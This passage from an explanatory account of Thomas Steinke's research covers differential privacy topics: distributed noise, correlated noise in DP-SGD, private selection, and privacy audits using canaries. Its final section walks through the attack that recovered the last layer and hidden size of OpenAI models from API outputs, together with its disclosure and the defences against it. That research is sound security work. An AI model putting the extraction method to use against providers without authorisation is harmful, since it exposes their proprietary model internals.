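No phone has to add enough noise to hide its own update by itself. If 10,000 phones each add noise with standard deviation c/10, the noise in the sum has standard deviation 10c, which is more than enough to hide any one phone's update. The phones must add their share for this to work, so the theorem's privacy guarantee is based only on the noise from trustworthy phones.

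The proof is difficult because a sum of discrete Gaussians is not a discrete Gaussian. Kairouz and his co-authors showed that the sum is extremely close to being one. If the noise on each phone has a standard deviation of two grid steps, the correction term in their formula is below 10⁻¹⁶. In their experiments on estimating averages, 16 bits per number were enough to nearly match a trusted server that adds ordinary Gaussian noise.

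### Noise that cancels itself

DP-SGD, the standard private training method, adds fresh noise at every step. The model is the sum of all its steps, so the noise piles up. After 1,000 steps it is about √1,000, or 32, times as large as the noise in one step. Correlated noise reduces this by subtracting part of the earlier noise later on. If $w_t$ is the fresh noise at step t, one good schedule adds

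$$\tilde w_t = w_t - \tfrac{1}{2}w_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{8}w_{t-2} - \tfrac{1}{16}w_{t-3} - \cdots$$

An attacker who sees every step can undo some of the cancelling, so the fresh noise must be larger, by a factor of about 1.8 for 1,000 steps. Even so, at the same ρ, the noise in the final sum is only about 3.3 times that of a single DP-SGD step, compared with 32 times for DP-SGD. This calculation assumes that each example appears in only one step and that DP-SGD gets no extra privacy from random batches.

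Experiments had shown the advantage of correlated noise before anyone could fully explain it. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023), which Steinke co-wrote, proved it for some simple learning problems. When the task is to estimate an average with learning rate η, the long-run error caused by DP-SGD's noise is proportional to η/ρ. With the best correlated noise, it is proportional to η² log²(1/η)/ρ, which is much smaller when η is small. The best schedule is the one above, with the coefficient for noise from t steps ago multiplied by (1−η)^t. Gradient descent gradually shrinks the effect of old noise by itself, so there is less of it to subtract. The error from limited data stays the same.

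For linear regression, the error from independent noise grows with the number of features. With correlated noise, it grows, up to a logarithmic factor, with an "effective dimension" that can be far smaller when the features mostly vary together. In directions where the data varies little, the gradients are too weak to pull the model back after noise has pushed it away. Correlated noise moves it back by subtracting noise added earlier. The sharpest regression results apply to a version without gradient clipping, and that version is not private. Choquette-Choo and colleagues need further assumptions to extend these results to the private version.

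Their analysis also reduced the computation the method needs. Earlier work found the best schedule with an optimisation whose running time grew with the cube of the number of steps. They replaced that optimisation with a formula that has one adjustable number. On image and text classification, the resulting method beat other efficient private methods and was competitive with those that need more computation.

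Companies were using correlated noise before these proofs. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), a book-length tutorial that Steinke co-wrote, reports that it is in industrial use around the world. Google used correlated noise to train what the company described as the first neural network in a product to learn directly from users' data under an announced differential privacy guarantee. Much of the tutorial is about practical obstacles, such as storage. Each step's noise is as large as the model, so storing all the earlier noise takes a lot of memory. Several of the schedules therefore need only a few stored vectors.

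### Data against computing time

Steinke and Günter Steinke of the University of Canterbury use overlapping groups of data for functions of unknown sensitivity. With this method, privacy requires both extra data and extra computing time.

Suppose there are n records and each run of the function leaves out m of them. The accuracy is about what one would get without privacy from n − m records, so m is the amount of data that the method "wastes". Leaving out less means more runs, because privacy requires a kind of backup. If any t records are corrupt, at least one run must have avoided all of them. The number t is at least about ln(1/δ)/ε, and grows extremely slowly with the number of possible answers. For 1,200 records and t = 10, some of the choices are:

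| How the runs divide the data | Records in each run | Records wasted | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 separate groups | 109 | 1,091 | 11 |
| All pairs of 12 parts | 200 | 1,000 | 66 |
| All triples of 13 parts | 277 | 923 | 286 |
| Every way to leave out 10 records | 1,190 | 10 | about 10²⁴ |

The first row is the older sample-and-aggregate method. The last row is a method that Steinke had published with three other researchers, which is unusable in practice for a dataset of this size. The new work connects these two extremes, and the middle rows are the options someone might use.

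Steinke and Steinke proved that the number of runs must be at least roughly $\binom{n}{t}/\binom{m}{t}$, which is about 2^t if each run uses half of the data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ)/ε is about 138. Even allowing for constants that the proof leaves open, strong privacy for a completely unknown function therefore requires either wasting most of the data or computing for an impossibly long time.

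### Choosing the best option with noise alone

Some private tasks require picking one option from many, such as the most common of a million search terms. The usual tool is the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random but strongly favours those with high scores. If there are N options and each person can change an option's score by at most 1, the chosen option's score is on average within about log N of the best, ignoring the privacy parameter.

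In *Open Problem: Selection via Low-Sensitivity Queries* (2025), Steinke asked whether the exponential mechanism is necessary, or whether an algorithm could do equally well if it saw the data only through answers to low-sensitivity questions, each with Gaussian noise. Nobody had solved the problem in the six years since he first posed it. He admitted that the exponential mechanism works fine in practice, but finding such an algorithm would mean that almost every private task comes down to adding noise. He thought it would be surprising if none existed.

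Asking for the score of every option works badly because, with a million options and a total ρ of 0.5, each answer needs noise of about 1,000. Steinke's partial solution arranges the options as the leaves of a binary tree and works down from the top. At each fork it measures, with noise, half the difference between the best score on the left and the best score on the right, then follows the side that appears better. A million options need only 20 of these measurements. The noise can lead to the wrong side, but this is likely only when the two sides are nearly equal, in which case the mistake lowers the score only slightly. The total expected loss in score is at most 0.34 · (log₂ N)^1.5 for N options, or about 30 for a million.

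*Nearly-Optimal Private Selection via Gaussian Mechanism*, by Ethan Leeman and Pasin Manurangsi of Google Research, nearly closed the remaining gap in November 2025. They start from the observation that Steinke's tree almost always finds the best option if that option leads the others by roughly √(log N). Their algorithm draws many random subsets of the options, some of which happen to include a very good option but not its close rivals. The algorithm calls itself to find such a subset and then runs the tree on it.

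| Method | Error, leaving out constants and ρ |
|---|---|
| Steinke's tree | (log N)^1.5 |
| Leeman and Manurangsi | log N · (log log N)^11 |
| Steinke's target | log N |

The improvement is theoretical for now. With up to 2^1000 options, Leeman and Manurangsi's recursive algorithm just runs Steinke's tree. Ignoring constants, the new formula gives a smaller error only once log N reaches about 49 digits. They did not try to lower the exponent of 11 and suspect that they could bring it close to 2, but they see no way for their technique to remove the extra factor entirely. The same question is further from an answer for Laplace noise, where Steinke's tree has an error of about (log N)² and the best their approach could achieve is about (log N)^1.5.

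## What did he and his Google colleagues show about what trained models leak?

A proof that a training method is private gives an upper bound on ε. It doesn't show whether the true ε is much smaller, or whether the program someone runs matches the proof. A privacy audit gives a lower bound by experiment. The auditor attacks the algorithm, measures how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε that could allow that success rate.

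If the two bounds nearly meet, neither can improve much. If the audit's lower bound is above the proof's upper bound, there is a mistake in the proof or the code. If it is far below, the proof may be too pessimistic, or there may be a better attack that nobody has tried.

Steinke did this work with Google colleagues who specialise in attacks on machine learning. Matthew Jagielski co-wrote all of his main papers on auditing, and Milad Nasr co-wrote all but the earliest. Nicholas Carlini joined them on two of the papers and later led the work on stealing part of a language model. Jagielski had already audited DP-SGD in 2020 with Alina Oprea and Jonathan Ullman, who had been Steinke's co-author since Harvard.

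### A guarantee that failed its test

In 2022 another research group released code for backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. It trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which beat the state of the art by a factor of 30. Tramèr, Terzis, Steinke and colleagues tested the claim in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022).

Their canary was one image of a digit with the wrong label and a small checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models on the usual data and another 100,000 on the same data plus the canary. They then guessed that a model had trained on the canary if its error on that image was below a fixed threshold. This flagged 4,922 of the models that had trained on it and 174 of those that had not. For any such test,

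$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the fraction of correct detections and FPR the fraction of false alarms. If ε were really 0.21, 174 false alarms should come with at most about 216 correct detections. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79.

The mistake was in the code, which applied the clipping limit to values it had already divided by the batch size, 4,096. One example's influence could therefore reach the full limit. The developers had assumed that averaging over the batch made this influence 4,096 times smaller, so they added 4,096 times too little noise. They accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

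They trained more than 250,000 models, though they point out that 1,000 would have been enough to refute the claim. Training a small digit classifier 1,000 times would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, but nobody can train a large language model that many times to run the same check.

### From thousands of runs to two

Audits needed so many runs partly because an (ε, δ) guarantee depends on rare events. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the most revealing outcomes may occur only once in 100,000 runs. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) avoid waiting for them in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* by using the fact that DP-SGD adds normally distributed noise. An auditor who knows the shape of the distribution can use the common outcomes to calculate how often the rare ones occur.

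Suppose an attack flags 31% of the models that trained on the canary and 23% of those that did not. Ignoring sampling error, the formula above gives an ε of only 0.3. If the noise is normal, however, the two rates also show how far apart the two bell curves are:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}),$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Here the curves are about 0.24 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

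Nasr and colleagues also take measurements at every step of training. At each step the auditor forms two batches, adds a canary gradient to one, and checks how far each noisy sum points in the canary's direction. Training takes thousands of steps, so two runs provide thousands of measurements. The auditor then uses the rules of composition to convert the ε of a single step into an ε for the whole run.

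On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a model with a proved ε of 8 had an audited ε of at least 5.80. A Bayesian version of the calculation gave 7.09. Without the assumption about the noise, the same two methods gave 3.63 and 5.07.

The greater precision also helps find bugs. Nasr and colleagues planted errors in programs with a claimed ε of 1.27. When they made the noise slightly too small, so that the true ε was 1.57, their audit detected the violation. The older methods missed the violation even when the true ε was 2.17. The paper won a distinguished paper award at the USENIX Security conference in 2023.

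This precision depends on seeing every update during training. Nasr and colleagues also tested the method using only finished models, training 1,000 with a canary and 1,000 without it. They could then show only that ε was at least about 1.6, compared with a proved value of 8.

### One training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many runs with many canaries in the same run:

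1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each one. Heads puts it in the training data, and tails leaves it out. All the ordinary examples stay in.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give every canary a score that should be higher if it was in the data. One option is how much the model's error on that canary fell during training.
4. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest. Make no guess about the rest.
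5. Count the correct guesses and compare the total with what a private algorithm would allow.

Other researchers had already tried testing many canaries at once, but they had no proof that the resulting bound was valid. A proof is difficult because all the guesses come from the same model, so they are not independent. The textbook method treats the m canaries as a group, but this multiplies ε by m and makes the audit useless.

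Steinke and his co-authors instead built on the link between privacy and generalisation, and on the coin flips that he and Lydia Zakynthinou had used to study overfitting. Take δ = 0 and suppose the auditor has seen the model and even knows the other canaries' coin flips. The remaining coin was fair, so, by Bayes' rule, differential privacy limits the chance that the guess is right to

$$p = \frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}.$$

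This holds for each canary in turn, whatever happened with the earlier ones. If W is the number of correct guesses out of r, then for every number v,

$$P[W \ge v] \le P[\mathrm{Binomial}(r,p) \ge v].$$

In other words, the auditor can do no better than someone flipping r independent coins that each land heads with probability p.

Suppose 780 of 1,000 guesses are right. If ε were 1, p would be 0.731, and the auditor would average at most about 731 right guesses. The chance of 780 or more would be less than one in 1,000, so ε = 1 is implausible. The auditor raises ε until that chance reaches 5%, which happens at p ≈ 0.757. Since ε = ln(p/(1−p)), the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.14. Using the 78% success rate directly would give 1.27, with no allowance for luck.

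The number of guesses also limits how large a bound an audit can prove. Even if all 1,000 guesses were right, the bound would be only about 5.8.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. As in the main two-run experiments, the auditor could see every update and insert artificial gradients:

| Proved ε | Two-run audit | One-run audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
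| 2 | – | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 5.80 | 3.5 |

At a proved ε of 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%, so a developer could audit the model they intend to use. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge makes the true confidence somewhat lower than 95%.

The paper won one of two outstanding paper awards at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. Gautam Kamath, who had worked with Steinke on the discrete Gaussian, called it a breakthrough because it cut the extra computation an audit needs from a prohibitive amount to almost none (Kamath, 2024, *NeurIPS 2023 Outstanding Paper*).

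### How much one run can miss

Auditing with one run can greatly underestimate the true ε, even with perfect scores and many canaries. Steinke and colleagues show this in an example with 100,000 canaries and no neural network. Each canary's score is +1 if it is in the data and −1 if it is out, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The true ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

An auditor who guesses for all 100,000 canaries is right only 69% of the time, which can show an ε of at most about 0.8. Guessing only for the 1,510 canaries with the most extreme scores gives 1,439 correct answers and raises the bound to 2.675. Making even fewer guesses would improve the success rate further, but the result would depend too much on chance.

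The rest of the gap comes mainly from δ. The definition allows a strange algorithm that usually protects privacy but one time in 20 reveals many canaries at once. An audit with 95% confidence has to allow for that possibility, which in this example effectively multiplies δ by more than 1,000. A failure probability of one in 100,000 then accounts for over 1% of the guesses. Real training algorithms probably don't work this way, but Steinke and colleagues found no general way to rule it out.

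Later researchers have tried to close the gap. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) confirms that the method cannot give a tight bound for the Gaussian mechanism, however carefully the auditor tunes it. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) identifies interference between canaries as the main obstacle. All the canaries affect the same model, which makes each one's effect harder to see, so adding more does not always help. Steinke and his colleagues had seen something similar in experiments with finished models, where too few canaries gave weak statistics and too many were more than the model could memorise.

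One remedy, from Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues, is to put the canaries into small sets, train on one from each set, and have the auditor guess which one it was. They showed that this gives better estimates, according to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025). That paper instead improves the scores the auditor uses. Some images are easy for a model whether or not it trained on them, so a low error on one of them is weak evidence that it did. Quantile regression predicts the score to expect for each image if it was left out of training, so the auditor can look for scores that are unusually high for that image.

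*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) returns to the idea behind the two-run audit and uses the full relationship between false alarms and missed detections, which a single pair of ε and δ describes only roughly. Its results are tight for several private algorithms. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proposes another improvement to one-run audits, and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) aims to eliminate the special training run.

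### When outsiders see only the final model

The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that attackers can see the model after every training step, but most companies release only the finished model or just let people query it. Hiding the earlier steps probably improves privacy, but mathematicians can prove this only under assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy.

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, offer an estimate instead. They pretend that the model's loss is a linear function of its parameters. A canary's gradient is then the same at every step, and the final model is just the starting point plus a sum of gradients and noise. Suppose there are T steps, each one includes the canary with probability q, and the noise has standard deviation σ relative to the clipping limit. The attacker then has to distinguish between

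$$\mathrm{Binomial}(T,q) + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T).$$

With 1,000 steps, q = 1% and σ = 1, the canary adds about 10 to a total whose noise has a standard deviation of about 32. A computer can calculate the exact ε for these two distributions before training begins.

They compared this estimate with the usual proof and with audits of finished models. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and also fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model, on a set of conversations:

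| Model | Batch size | Usual proof | Linear estimate | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The usual ε gets much worse with smaller batches, but the estimate, the audit result and the model's quality hardly change. Steinke and colleagues take this as evidence that the very large batches usually recommended may be unnecessary. Such batches require a lot of compute for large models.

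The linear estimate is not a guarantee. They built artificial cases in which the final model's parameters store a record of every training step. An attacker then learns as much from the final model as from all the steps, and ε is as large as the usual proof allows. They consider such cases very unlikely in practice.

The true ε may also be higher than an audited value of 1.7. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) also examined only finished models, but chose the starting parameters to make the canary as visible as possible. Their audits reached 4.96 on CIFAR-10 and 6.48 on a dataset of handwritten digits, against a proved ε of 10. This is a fair test of the usual proof, which covers any starting parameters, though a developer would not normally let an attacker choose them. At least part of the gap between audited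 and proved values in other audits therefore comes from weaker attacks.

### Recovering a layer of a commercial language model

A model's answers can also reveal information about the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models that the company offered only through a paid interface. It was the first attack to extract exact information about the inside of a commercial language model from its answers. Steinke is one of 13 authors listed on the paper in the conference proceedings, and it won a best paper award at ICML 2024, another leading machine learning conference.

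The attack relies on the fact that multiplying a vector by a matrix can't produce more independent numbers than the vector contains. A language model turns the text it has read into a hidden vector $g$ of h numbers. Its last layer multiplies $g$ by a matrix $W$ to give a score for each of the l tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden vectors of the openly released LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. With hidden vectors of that size, a list of 100,000 scores contains at most a few thousand independent numbers.

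In a tiny model with five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, all the possible lists of scores lie on a single plane in five-dimensional space. Someone who sees enough lists can notice this and conclude that h = 2. In general, let each column of a matrix $Q$ be the list of scores for a different text. Then

$$Q = WH,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors. The rank of $Q$, which is the number of independent directions among its columns, cannot be more than h. It equals h once there are enough varied texts.

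In practice, rounding errors add a little variation in every direction. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the singular value decomposition, $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$, which measures how much the columns vary in each direction. The first h values are large, and then they drop sharply. They checked this on six open models of known size, and the estimate was exact or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

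The same decomposition gives the last layer, but only in the form

$$U\Sigma = WG,$$

where $G$ is an unknown h × h matrix. The outputs cannot reveal $G$, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}g$ would produce exactly the same scores.

Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models in this form. They found that the models' hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. The researchers also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. They estimated that recovering the full last layer of one version of that model would cost less than $2,000, and chose not to do it.

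They got OpenAI's permission before extracting any parameters and deleted the data afterwards. Before publishing, they disclosed the attack to every provider they knew was vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so keeping it secret would probably not have protected the providers for long.

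The attack recovers neither the training data nor the other layers, which contain most of what a large model has learned. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it past the last layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. But the hidden size does give a rough idea of the whole model's size, which companies often keep secret.

Carlini and colleagues doubted that restricting the interface would be a lasting solution, because developers have legitimate uses for the restricted features and attackers may find other ways to work out the same scores. Another defence is to add fake dimensions to the last layer and fill them with small random values. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024. Adding noise to the scores also works but can make the model less useful.

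Later theoretical work suggests that a simpler kind of model would be much more vulnerable to copying. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) gives an efficient method for fully copying any model in a family that includes hidden Markov models, an early type of language model. In that family, a limited number of dimensions captures everything about how past text affects future text, whereas in a transformer like GPT-4, the small hidden vector limits only the scores for the next token.
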